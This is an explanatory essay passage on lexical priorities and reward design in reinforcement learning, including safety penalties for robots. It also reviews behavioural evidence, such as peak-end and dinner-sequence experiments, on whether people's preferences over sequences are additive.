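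In the terms of conjoint measurement, the medical criteria violate step independence. A reminder to drink is worth something in an answer that sends the patient to hospital in time, but little or nothing in one that doesn't. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) records which criteria depend on which others and adjusts the scores before adding them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, whatever its other merits.

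## Priorities that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh

A rule that cancels an answer's whole reward for failing one essential criterion puts that criterion above all the others combined. Instructions to robots often have the same form, for example "never injure anyone, then deliver quickly". If a delivery company means this literally, it prefers whichever of two policies has the lower chance of an injury, however small the difference and however many fewer parcels that policy delivers. It compares deliveries only if the chances are exactly equal. This is called lexical priority, because dictionaries order words in the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

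We can describe a policy by a pair $(s, d)$, where $s$ is the chance that nobody gets hurt and $d$ is the expected number of deliveries. The company's ranking is then

$$(s, d) \succ (s', d') \quad\text{if and only if}\quad s > s', \text{ or } s = s' \text{ and } d > d'$$

At the crowded crossing, the cautious policy gives $(1, 1)$ and the hasty one gives $(0.98, 1.96)$, so the cautious policy is better. It would be better even if the hasty robot delivered a million parcels.

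### Why one number is not enough

When outcomes are certain and days are short, a single number can represent this priority, because a reward of −100 for an injury outweighs anything nine deliveries can add. Lotteries are harder to represent because probabilities vary continuously. Debreu argued in 1954 that no real-valued function $u$ can rank all the pairs correctly.

Suppose such a function $u$ exists. For every safety level $s$, the pair $(s, 1)$ is better than $(s, 0)$, so there is a gap between $u(s, 0)$ and $u(s, 1)$, and every gap contains a fraction. If $s'$ is higher than $s$, then $(s', 0)$ is better than $(s, 1)$, so the gap for $s'$ lies entirely above the gap for $s$. Every safety level therefore has a fraction of its own. But we can arrange all fractions in a numbered list, and we can't do this with all the numbers between 0 and 1. There aren't enough fractions for every safety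 level to have its own, so $u$ doesn't exist.

Because the argument doesn't depend on sums, steps or discounting, it rules out any score that is a single number, however engineers calculate it. It requires a continuum of safety levels, since a company with finitely many policies could always use each policy's rank as its score.

Lexical preferences violate the continuity axiom but can satisfy the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including independence. The mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out in 1954 what such preferences look like. Each outcome has a list of numbers instead of a single number, and a lottery's list is the average of its outcomes' lists, weighted by their probabilities. Of two lotteries, the preferred one has the larger number at the first position where their lists differ. With finitely many outcomes, a finite list is enough. If continuity also holds, the list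 needs only one number, which is ordinary utility.

Hausner's theorem also determines which changes of scale are admissible. For a list with two entries, they are

$$u_1' = a\,u_1 + k, \qquad u_2' = b\,u_2 + c\,u_1 + l \qquad (a, b > 0)$$

where $c$ can be any number. Let $u_1$ measure safety and $u_2$ deliveries. We may add any multiple of the safety entry to the delivery entry, because we only look at deliveries when the safety entries are equal, and then the added amounts are equal too. So it isn't meaningful to say that an injury costs as much as a hundred deliveries, or as much as a million.

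### Safety first, step by step

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extended Hausner's theorem to trajectories. They keep completeness, transitivity and independence, and add memorylessness, except that some steps may end the task and make everything afterwards irrelevant. The utility then has the familiar form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \Gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

but $u$ and $r$ are lists, and the multiplier $\Gamma(t)$ is a table of numbers. It gives each entry a positive multiplier of its own and lets higher priorities affect lower ones, but never the reverse. For steps that end the task, it is zero.

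When trajectories can have any length, a finite list doesn't always suffice, so the theorem isn't quite right as stated. Someone could care infinitely more about each additional step than about all earlier ones. They would then compare two lotteries by the longest trajectory to which the lotteries give different chances. Representing these preferences would take an infinitely long list, even though they satisfy every axiom.

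To get a list of exactly two entries, Shakerinava and colleagues assume that there is one outcome, $o^\dagger$, which is infinitely bad. Their safety-first axiom states that for any safe lotteries $p$ and $q$ and any chance $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\varepsilon\,o^\dagger + (1 - \varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q$$

even if $p$ is wonderful and $q$ is dreary. We can see from this why continuity fails. Consider a gamble between five deliveries and an injury. As long as there is any chance of an injury, the gamble is worse than a single delivery. Once that chance reaches zero, the gamble is better. At no point is it exactly as good.

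If continuity still holds among safe outcomes, a safe outcome has utility $(0, u')$, where $u'$ is an ordinary utility, and an unsafe one has utility $(-1, 0)$. A lottery's utility is the average over its outcomes, so its first entry is minus the chance of an injury. At the crossing, the cautious policy has utility $(0, 1)$ and the hasty one has $(-0.02, 1.96)$. The paper describes the second entry as the expected utility given safety, which would be 2 for the hasty policy, but its formula multiplies that number by the chance of safety. This difference doesn't affect how lotteries are ranked, because we compare second entries only when the chances of safety are equal.

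For a safe step $t$ that doesn't end the task, the utility is

$$u(t \cdot h) = \big(u_1(h),\;\; (1 + u_1(h))\,r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u_2(h)\big)$$

Without discounting, a delivery followed by the hasty errand is worth $(-0.02,\; 0.98 + 1.96) = (-0.02, 2.94)$. The second entry is 98% of three deliveries. The first delivery counts for only 0.98 because a later injury would cancel it.

Under these preferences, nothing that happens after an injury matters either, so a robot that has hurt one person has no reason to avoid hurting a second. A company that objects to this could use the expected number of injuries as the first entry. Hausner's theorem allows that, but the safety-first axiom doesn't, because that axiom treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad.

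Planning remains almost as simple as with ordinary rewards. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that if every entry of the list is discounted, some policy that uses neither memory nor randomness is best from every starting state. This theorem does not cover the safety-first utility, because its safety entry has no discount. For tasks of a fixed length, however, the theorem by Colaço Carr and colleagues on goals without rewards guarantees an optimal policy.

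### The Archimedean trap

Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, argues from such priorities that reinforcement learning with ordinary, real-valued rewards will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that adding a positive number to itself enough times gives a total larger than any given number. Suppose a robotic surgeon can make an endless series of mistakes, each significantly worse than the last but all significantly better than killing the patient, where "significantly" means a difference in reward of at least some fixed positive amount $r$. After enough mistakes, the reward falls below whatever number we chose for the patient's death, so no real-valued rewards can represent these priorities. Alexander holds that a generally intelligent system should be able to attempt such tasks.

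The mathematics is correct, but it depends on the fixed amount $r$. If we only want the right order, we can give the mistakes rewards of −1/2, −3/4, −7/8 and so on, and the death −1. In Debreu's case, by contrast, no rewards could give even the right order. Alexander acknowledges that rewards can preserve the order here and points out that they then bunch together.

Bunching does harm only when there are gambles. The tenth mistake has a reward of about −0.999, and a gamble with a 99.8% chance of killing the patient and a 0.2% chance of doing no harm is worth −0.998, so the surgeon would rather take the gamble. The argument therefore has some force, but only against averaging such rewards over gambles.

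The example also needs infinitely many mistakes, and for a robot with a finite list of outcomes, some finite penalty is always large enough. Alexander replies with a case in which large finite numbers eventually fail. A red button always pays 1. A blue button pays an infinite reward on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th press and so on, and nothing otherwise. If an engineer replaces the infinite reward with 1,000,000, the substitute fails after the blue button's 1,048,576th press, because the next payment is another 1,048,576 presses away and the red button now pays more. The engineer could make the payments grow, but Alexander objects that this means writing the right behaviour into the rewards by hand, which is only possible in a very simple environment. That is true, though one large enough number is sufficient for a robot with a known working life.

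The step from rewards to general intelligence is less convincing. A system can attempt a task even if the rewards in its training didn't represent that task exactly. For example, developers train language models on ordinary numerical rewards, and these models can still try to follow an instruction that sets absolute priorities.

Alexander proposes two remedies. The first is to learn from preferences instead of rewards, but the most common methods turn those preferences back into real numbers, as the Bradley–Terry model does, so they don't avoid the problem. The second is to use numbers that include infinities. In one such system, formal Laurent series, a reward might be $5\epsilon^{-1} - 2 + 3\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is infinitely small. We compare two of these one coefficient at a time, starting with the largest power of $1/\epsilon$, as we do with Hausner's lists. Alexander considers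 this system too limited and prefers the surreal numbers, which contain infinities of many more sizes, but hesitates to call them practical.

### How large a penalty has to be

Engineers who want safety to come first usually just give injuries a very negative reward. Suppose a risky policy earns $\Delta R$ more than a safe one and has a chance of an injury that is higher by $\Delta p$. With a penalty of $K$ for an injury, the safe policy has the higher expected return exactly when

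$$K > \frac{\Delta R}{\Delta p}$$

At the crossing, this gives 0.96 / 0.02 = 48. If 10 units of reward are at stake, the penalty has to exceed the following:

| Difference in risk | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 10,000,000 |

Whatever penalty the engineers choose, there is a difference in risk too small for it.

Discounting makes this worse. With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty 100 steps away counts for about 0.6% of its size, since $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$. A penalty of 10,000 shrinks to about 59. To stop the robot from taking 10 units now in exchange for an extra risk of 0.001 a hundred steps later, the penalty would have to exceed about 1.7 million. A robot can also increase its return by postponing an injury it could have prevented.

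A larger penalty doesn't help with risks that the robot never meets in training. If one errand in a million ends in an injury, a robot that practises 100,000 errands has about a 90% chance of never seeing an injury, in which case the penalty can't change what it learns. A robot that learns with lists of rewards has the same problem, because it has to estimate the same risk from the same errands.

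### The best policy and the whole ranking

In a finite problem, some finite penalty is always enough to make a lexically best policy optimal, even though no penalty reproduces the lexical ranking.

A finite penalty can be enough because a problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many policies that don't involve chance. Among these there is a smallest difference in risk between the safest policies and the others, and a largest difference in reward. If the penalty exceeds the largest difference in reward divided by the smallest difference in risk, no unsafe policy can have the highest score. Policies that involve chance can't score higher than the best policy that doesn't. Operations researchers have studied weights like this penalty for decades, for example in *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (1982). Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev (2018)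 warn that finding them can take a long time.

The ranking fails because policies can involve chance. Suppose the robot may also stay idle all day, or may be cautious on most days and hasty on 1% of them, chosen at random. The table lists four policies from lexically best to worst:

| Policy | Chance of injury | Deliveries | Return with a penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 1 | 1 |
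| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hasty on 1% of days | 0.0002 | 1.0096 | 0.81 |
| Hasty | 0.02 | 1.96 | −18.04 |

The penalty ranks the right policy first, but it ranks the occasionally hasty robot above the idle one. A penalty of a million corrects the order of these two, but it still ranks a robot that is hasty less than once in 20,000 days above the idle one. Since a robot can be hasty as rarely as we like, every penalty will rank some hasty robot too high.

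Suppose a ranking of policies depends only on their expected returns under several rewards that share a discount factor. Skalse and Abate proved that if a single Markov reward gives this ranking, then a weighted sum of those rewards does too. This is because an expected return is always a weighted sum of how often the robot takes each action. If the single reward's expected return depends on the actions only through the separate returns, it must be a weighted sum of those returns.

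No weighted sum of two rewards gives a lexical ranking, in which the second reward only breaks ties in the first, except in degenerate cases. These include cases where the two rewards rank all policies in the same order or in exactly opposite orders. The theorem also implies that no weighted sum can rank policies by their worst score or by how many targets they meet, again with a few trivial exceptions.

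The two results are compatible because making one policy optimal is different from ranking every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate point out that, for any policy that chooses its action from the current state without using chance, some reward makes that policy optimal. For instance, we can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot does what the policy would do, and 0 otherwise. But such a reward may rank the other policies absurdly.

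The rest of the ranking matters because training rarely finds the best policy. Skalse and Abate note that finding it is usually not feasible in robotics, so the reward has to correctly rank the imperfect policies that training does produce. Many of these policies are partly random, because learning algorithms try random actions and often never stop doing so completely. If training can reach only the idle robot and the occasionally hasty one, a penalty of 1,000 favors the hasty robot, which sometimes injures people, even though a company with lexical preferences would want the idle one.

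### The smallest sufficient penalty

Engineers could respond by choosing an enormous penalty, but large penalties slow down learning. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, therefore looked for the smallest penalty that guarantees safety. They consider tasks without discounting that end when the robot reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. If all other rewards lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, the reward for an unsafe state should be just below

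$$\bar{R} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

The diameter, $D$, is the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to finish from any state. The controllability, $C$, is the smallest difference between two policies in the chance of finishing safely, where each pair is compared from the state in which they differ most. We leave out pairs of equally safe policies, because otherwise $C$ would usually be 0. The formula is again the reward at stake divided by the difference in risk, with the worst case for both. If rewards range from −1 to 5, $D$ is 20 and $C$ is 0.01, the reward for an injury has to be below −12,000.

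If the penalty is below this bound, every optimal policy has the lowest possible chance of reaching an unsafe state, whatever the other rewards are. A much milder penalty may be enough for a particular task. At the crossing, where the choice is between the cautious and the hasty policy, rewards range from 0 to 1, $D$ is 2 and $C$ is 0.02, so the formula gives −100, but any penalty below −48 is enough. The paper also states that every penalty milder than the bound leads to unsafe behaviour. The crossing is a counterexample, and so is any task in which the safest route is also the quickest.

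Calculating $D$ and $C$ exactly would require knowing how every policy behaves from every state, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the robot estimate the penalty while it learns. The robot tracks the lowest and highest values it has given to any state, and uses the lowest minus the highest as its reward for unsafe states. This estimate leaves out $C$, but they expect the penalty to grow anyway, because accidents lower the robot's value estimates.

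They first tested the method on a small grid where a learner had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. A random action replaced a quarter of the learner's moves. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small ones led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew when they made the moves more random.

In a harder test, a simulated robot had to drive to a goal past obstacles. Three standard methods earned high rewards but kept colliding, even though two of them had an explicit limit of zero collisions. The new method had far fewer collisions but earned lower rewards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes robots very risk-averse, that it works only when an unsafe state ends the task, and that it doesn't distinguish lesser harms, such as breaking a vase, from greater ones, such as hitting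 a baby.

### Giving up everything for a negligible risk

Few companies that thought about the consequences would want lexical priority, although we have assumed so far that this one does. If leaving the depot carries a one-in-a-billion chance of an injury and staying inside carries none, a robot with lexical preferences never leaves. If both options carry some risk, it takes the safer one, even if the difference is one in a trillion and the safer option means making no deliveries. The goal of delivering quickly then has almost no influence, because two policies rarely have exactly the same risk. A robot also has to estimate risks from experience, and two estimates are almost never equal, so tiny errors in them would decide what it does.

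Shakerinava and colleagues concede that lexical objectives are appropriate only when people refuse all trade-offs, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice, although some people do answer surveys as if they refused them. They suggest using these objectives, for example, to keep an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment. This case is more promising than street traffic because, if many policies keep the system inside with certainty, they tie on safety and the second priority can decide among them.

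A common way to soften lexical priority is to set a limit on risk. For example, the company might accept any policy with at most a 1% chance of an injury and pick the one with the most deliveries. The robot can now leave the depot. But risk below the limit doesn't count against a policy, so the robot will use up its whole allowance for even the smallest gain. At the crossing, its best policy is to toss a coin each day and be hasty on heads and cautious on tails. This gives exactly a 1% chance of an injury and 1.48 deliveries on average. No penalty for injuries makes this the only optimal policy. The hasty policy is best when the penalty is below 48, the cautious one is best when it is above 48, and at 48 they tie with each other and with every mixture of the two.

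If no policy meets the limit, the company also has to say what the robot should do. A lexical ranking still picks the safest policy. When some policies have no risk, a limit of zero and a lexical ranking lead to the same choice.

Limits violate the independence axiom, as the 1% limit did when the customer might cancel. They can also violate continuity. Suppose a driverless taxi should save as much energy as possible while keeping its average delay at or below 5 minutes:

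| Plan | Average delay | Energy saved | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 min | 2 kWh | Yes |
| B | 7 min | 4 kWh | No |
| C | 1 min | 0 kWh | Yes |

A is better than C, and C is better than B because B breaks the limit. But no gamble between A and B is exactly as good as C. Any chance of B pushes the average delay above 5 minutes, which makes the gamble worse than C. With no chance of B, the gamble is just A, which is better than C. Bowling and colleagues use similar examples to show that constrained objectives can break both axioms. Lexical preferences break only continuity.

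Losing independence has practical drawbacks. Besides having to toss coins, a robot with a limit may need to know where it is likely to start. If half of its days began somewhere harmless, it could be hasty at the crossing on the other half and still stay within 1%. What it should do at the crossing would then depend on how often it starts elsewhere. But limits can express a great deal. Miura proved that limits on several rewards can separate any set of acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones, provided that none of the policies involve chance and no acceptable policy visits states and takes actions exactly as often as an unacceptable one. This takes at most one limit for each unacceptable policy.

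Another way to soften lexical priority is slack, which means treating small differences in risk as ties. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, Wray and co-authors published a planning method of this kind in 2015 and proved that it converges. Slack sounds sensible, but it can lead to circular preferences. Suppose the company ignores differences in risk of up to 0.1 percentage points:

| Policy | Chance of injury | Deliveries |
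|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0% | 1 |
| Medium | 0.08% | 2 |
| Fast | 0.16% | 3 |

Medium is better than slow because they tie on risk and medium delivers more. Fast is better than medium for the same reason. But slow is better than fast, because fast is riskier by more than 0.1 points, which is too much to count as a tie.

We can avoid the circle by measuring slack from the safest policy available. When all three are available, slow is the safest, medium is close enough to it, and the company chooses medium. If slow becomes unavailable, medium is the safest, fast is close enough to it, and the company chooses fast. Removing a policy the company wouldn't have chosen changes its choice, so no fixed ranking of the policies can describe what it wants.

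A company that would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of an injury for a day's deliveries doesn't have lexical preferences, and it may not need limits or slack either. A finite penalty for injuries satisfies all the axioms, and a break-even gamble can determine its size, as in the crossing example.

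## Whether people's preferences over sequences are additive

It is a question of fact whether anyone would accept such a gamble and whether people's preferences meet the other conditions for being represented by a sum. Psychologists and economists have tested several of these conditions with cold water, dinners, medical procedures and lotteries, and many people violate them. It is harder to tell whether these people have goals that no sum represents or are making mistakes.

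### When an experience is the sum of its moments

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, worked out when the value of a whole experience is the sum of the values of its moments. They start from instant utility, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a moment feels to the person living through it. People can report it by turning a dial. Its zero isn't arbitrary, because some moments are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. They then impose three conditions:

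- Adding a neutral stretch doesn't change the total.
- Making a moment more pleasant never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

These hold exactly when there is a function $v$, with $v(0) = 0$, such that experiences rank by

$$\int v(\text{instant utility at time } t)\, dt$$

There is no discounting, and the order of the moments makes no difference.

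The third condition is a form of step independence. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin admit that it fails for activities. For example, whether a strenuous walk or a book is better in the afternoon depends on whether you spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. They think the condition is reasonable for instant utility, because tiredness from the tennis already affects how the walk feels.

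This is a theory of how people should add up their experiences. The experiments show that people often judge them differently.

### Adding a milder pain

If we add an unpleasant step to the end of a sequence, the sum of its rewards must fall, with or without discounting. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested whether people's preferences follow this rule, using 32 male students. In one trial, each student held a hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the other, he held his other hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenters secretly warmed the water by about one degree. Half the students had the longer trial first. When later asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. In a replication, 24 of 37 did.

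The students also recorded their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. Discomfort fell by at least two points during the extra 30 seconds for 21 of them, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4, and 17 of these 21 chose the longer trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief, and six of them chose the shorter trial and five the longer. The warmer water still hurt, and everyone took his hand out as soon as he could.

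These choices fit the peak-end rule, that people judge a past episode by the average of its worst moment and its last. For the 21 students who felt relief, this average is about 8.5 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one. The rule leaves out how long the episode lasted. In an experiment with film clips, some lasting 45 seconds and others two minutes, the peak-end average correlated 0.77 with people's overall ratings of pleasant clips and 0.69 with those of unpleasant ones. Once the researchers controlled for this average, the correlations between length and ratings were 0.06 and −0.02. In a follow-up, participants ranked the unpleasant clips to minimise the total unpleasantness for future viewers. Length had no effect on their rankings, though it should clearly matter for that task.

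Medical procedures give similar results. Among colonoscopy patients in Toronto, the peak-end average correlated at 0.67 with their later rating of the whole procedure. The procedure's duration correlated at only 0.03 with that rating, although some procedures lasted 4 minutes and others over an hour.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) then ran a randomised trial with 682 patients, reported in *Memories of colonoscopy*. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients rated the whole procedure 4.4 out of 10 for discomfort, compared with 4.9 in the other group. Their procedure took about a minute longer on average, so if they had added up their pain, they should have rated it 1% or 2% worse, but they rated it 10% better. Some of the difference may be luck,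 because they also reported slightly less pain at the beginning and in the middle.

The effect on behaviour was smaller. Over about five years, 53% of patients who had the longer procedure came back for another colonoscopy, against 48% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and abnormal findings.

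People can neglect duration even when the total is easy to calculate. In an experiment in *The Hedonics of Debt*, researchers raised the cost of a car loan until the car cost 40% more than its retail price. Participants were much less willing to buy when the increase came from larger monthly payments or a larger final payment. A longer loan or a larger down payment had no significant effect on their willingness to buy.

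### Averages and totals

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results on how people judge past experiences. The average of an experience's peak and end had a correlation of 0.58 with overall judgments, so it accounted for about a third of the variation in them. The average over all moments predicted these judgments about as well, and duration had almost no effect.

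Averages and totals rank equally long experiences the same way, so some of the evidence against the peak-end rule supports a sum. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, review a study of whole days in three national samples. The average of people's feelings, weighted by how long each lasted, best predicted how they rated the day, and the end of the day hardly mattered. Since all days are equally long, a sum predicts the same result.

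The same review describes a study of holidays lasting between 2 and 16 days, in which the average was again the best predictor of how happy people remembered being. Because these holidays varied in length, one could have a higher total but a lower average than another. But the question may explain the result, since someone who says how happy they were on holiday is probably reporting an average, even if they would much rather have two weeks than two days.

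How long people wait before judging also matters. Li and colleagues report that the influence of the peak and the end fades somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event. Their own survey of 324 patients can't distinguish between the rules, because patients' trust in their doctor correlated almost equally with their rating of the end of the visit (0.86) and their rating of the visit as it went along (0.84). Patients also gave all these ratings together, a few minutes after leaving.

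### Improving and spread-out sequences

People often want good things to come last. In one survey, 83% preferred a salary that rose from \$23,000 to \$27,000 over five years to one that fell from \$27,000 to \$23,000. This preference conflicts with discounting, but not with step independence, because a sum can give later years more weight.

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, found a pattern that is harder to explain. They asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about free dinners, and 86% preferred a fancy French restaurant to a Greek one. Of these, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when they would get both dinners, a month apart, 57% put the French one last, so at least 37% gave both answers.

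No single value for each dinner, multiplied by a weight for each month, fits both answers. The first answer requires the earlier month to have more weight and the second requires it to have less. Separate values for each month do fit:

| | In one month | In two months |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner at home | 0 | 0 |
| Greek dinner | 6 | 3 |
| French dinner | 10 | 8 |

On its own, the French dinner is worth more in one month (10) than later (8). With both dinners, having the Greek one first gives 6 + 8 = 14, and having the French one first gives 10 + 3 = 13.

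Loewenstein and Prelec saw the same pattern when they replaced the Greek dinner with dinner at home, and separate values can't explain that. Most people eat at home on most nights, so "French dinner in one month" and "French dinner in one month, dinner at home in two" describe the same plan. Anyone who changes their answer between these descriptions has ranked the same two plans in opposite orders. No single assignment of numbers to whole plans can represent both rankings, even if the numbers aren't sums.

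Loewenstein and Prelec also asked 48 museum visitors to plan two weekends away, one with friends and one with an irritating aunt. When the visits were on consecutive weekends, 90% put the aunt first if the visits started this weekend, and 83% did if they started in six months. When the visits were six months apart, only 52% put the aunt first. Loewenstein and Prelec argue that no set of weights fits these answers, because if each weekend has more weight than the one before, a weekend six months away should have much more weight than this one. But the evidence is weaker than they suggest, because a small majority still put the aunt first, and they didn't ask about the 25 pairs of neighbouring weekends in between.

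A direct test of step independence has to change a step that both sequences share. Suppose someone can have a French dinner on one of the next two weekends. If they will eat at home on the third weekend, they choose the second weekend for the French dinner. If they will have a lobster dinner on the third weekend, they choose the first, to keep the two treats apart. In each choice, the third weekend is the same for both options, so no sum of separate values for the weekends can fit both choices. Loewenstein and Prelec conclude that a wish to spread good things evenly over time explains at least some of the violations of additivity they observed.

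### Correlated payments

Suppose you have an equal chance of receiving €10 or €5 now, and the same chance again later. The two payments could always match, always differ, or be independent. If their values add, you should be indifferent among these three arrangements.

Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, asked people what sure payment today would be exactly as good as each kind of lottery. They did not ask people to choose between the lotteries because a direct comparison might exaggerate the difference. On average, people valued lotteries with differing payments most and those with matching payments least. Rohde and Yu report that two earlier experiments using direct choices also found that people preferred differing payments to matching ones.

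Subjects' preferences varied a lot, which the averages don't show. Between 21% and 31% of subjects preferred more correlation, and between 29% and 46% were indifferent to it, which is consistent with a sum of rewards.

The independent lottery has four possible sequences, each with a probability of 25%, so it is the same as an even chance of the matching lottery or the differing one. Under the independence axiom, it must rank between them, so anyone who prefers differing payments to independent ones must also prefer independent payments to matching ones. Most of Rohde and Yu's subjects didn't have the same attitude in both comparisons. Some of these differences are probably noise, since people can't state a sure equivalent exactly. But if they are real, these subjects don't maximise the expected value of any utility, additive or not.

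Correlation aversion therefore doesn't prove that the values of the payments aren't additive. People may add up each sequence correctly and then give too little weight to the better one. For example, someone who treats a 50% chance of the better result as 42% values the matching lottery at 0.42 × 20 + 0.58 × 10 = €14.20. They prefer the differing lottery because it always pays €15 in total. They still rank all sure sequences by their sum, and depart from expected value only in how they weight the chances.

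### Years of health

Health services often compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. They score each year from 0 (as bad as being dead) to 1 (full health) and add up the scores. Ten years at 0.8 and five at 0.5 come to 10.5 QALYs, whichever comes first.

In 2008, Han Bleichrodt and Martin Filko tested whether preferences are additive, using questions that didn't rely on expected utility. The QALY model did well for the group as a whole but less well for individuals, most of whose preferences fitted a more general formula. Both can be true if some people depart from the sum in one direction and others in the opposite direction. In that case, a health service can use the sum to divide a budget among thousands of patients, but a doctor who wants to know what one patient would choose has to ask that patient.

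### Refusing to trade

Continuity is harder to test than additivity. In 1995, Clive Spash and Nick Hanley reported that a substantial share of the people they surveyed refused to trade biodiversity for other goods, which looks like lexical priority.

However, refusing a trade doesn't prove lexical priority. If someone turns down £1,000 in exchange for a one-in-a-thousand increase in the chance that a species dies out, this shows only that the species is worth more than £1 million to them. If they still refuse when the increase is one in a million, it is worth more than £1 billion. Any finite list of refusals is consistent with some finite value, so no survey can prove that a person has lexical preferences. But a single trade they accept on reflection is strong evidence that they don't.

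Respondents may also refuse a trade in protest, because they believe polluters should pay or object to putting a price on nature at all. Researchers can check for this by changing the form of the trade, for example from a tax to a donation, or from money to a longer journey to work. A person with lexical preferences should refuse every form, while someone who objects only to the tax should accept some of the others.

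### Whether these are mistakes

One reply is to set these choices aside as errors, using Bowling and colleagues' distinction between goals and behaviour. The cold-water experiment supports this reply. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the longer trial a mistake, and doubt that the students would have kept a hand in the slowly warming water if someone had offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. After comparing how long the trials had lasted, one student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

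More direct evidence comes from another experiment, in which people read discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes and judged how bad the whole episode was. They judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, although the second only adds five more minutes of discomfort. But Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report that people who choose between two such series side by side almost always pick the one with less discomfort. If people change their answer once they see both options together, it is reasonable to count the first answer as an error.

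Experience doesn't always correct the error. In an experiment with unpleasant noises, people tended to prefer ten loud seconds followed by four quieter ones to the ten loud seconds alone, and this preference didn't change over ten rounds of choices.

The reply works less well for the other findings. Someone who spreads out two good dinners, or who wants to avoid two low payments in a row, usually has a reason they still accept on reflection. Correlation aversion also stayed about the same when Rohde and Yu changed how they presented the lotteries. People must give up one of their two answers about the French dinner and dinner at home, but it isn't obvious which. If the fuller description gives the better answer, correcting the mistake leads people to put the French dinner last, which is further from an ordinary discounted sum.

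### Whether memories count

The students may have chosen well by a different standard, since most of them remembered the longer trial as less unpleasant. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin illustrate the gap between experience and choice with a patient who has severe amnesia and owns two toasters, one of which gives electric shocks. Every morning the patient has forgotten the shocks and is indifferent between the toasters, so an observer can't infer the pain from these choices.

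People without amnesia also live with their memories, and a sum can include the value of those memories. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin count the slide shows and stories after a safari as part of its value. In the cold-water experiment, the extra 30 seconds had an average discomfort of about 6.5 for the students who felt relief, or roughly 190 points when added up second by second. If the better memory made them feel 0.1 points better whenever they thought about the trial, they would have to think about it for more than half an hour to make up for the extra discomfort. People are unlikely to think that long about a hand in cold water, but they quite possibly would about a wedding or a difficult birth.

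A person may also care about the shape of a life and not only about how its moments feel. For example, they may prefer early failure and late success to the reverse. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin allow for this by applying their theory only where it has already been decided, as a separate value judgment, that experienced pleasure and pain are the right standard.

Experiments can show which standard people adopt when they know the facts, but not which standard is right. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, argues that doctors shouldn't prolong a painful procedure to improve the patient's memory of it without telling the patient, and points out that nobody knows whether the effect would survive if they did tell them. Testing this would also help to separate the two replies. Patients who understand the trade-off and still ask for the longer procedure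 value the memory or what it helps them do later. If most patients refuse, that suggests the earlier ratings misrepresented what they wanted.

### Whether more detail restores the sum

Perhaps the experiments only show that the researchers described the steps too crudely. Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that people get used to their current situation and judge what comes next by comparison with it. We can include this by adding a term for the change since the previous step. If $x_t$ is how good step $t$ is on its own, $x_0$ is the starting level and $k$ is the importance of change, then

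$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big[x_t + k\,(x_t - x_{t-1})\big] = \sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t + k\,(x_n - x_0)$$

The intermediate changes cancel, as potentials do in reward shaping, leaving a bonus for ending well. If we count discomfort as negative and start from 0, the series 2, 5, 8 has a total of $-15 - 8k$, and the series 2, 5, 8, 4 has a total of $-19 - 4k$. The longer series is better whenever $k$ is greater than 1.

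This explanation differs from the peak-end rule in ways that we can test. The series 2, 5, 8, 4 and 5, 5, 5, 4 have the same sum and the same last step, so they tie for every $k$. Under the peak-end rule, the first scores 6 for discomfort and the second 4.5, so the second is better. (If declines count for more than equal improvements, as Loewenstein and Prelec suggest, the changes no longer cancel and the tie disappears.)

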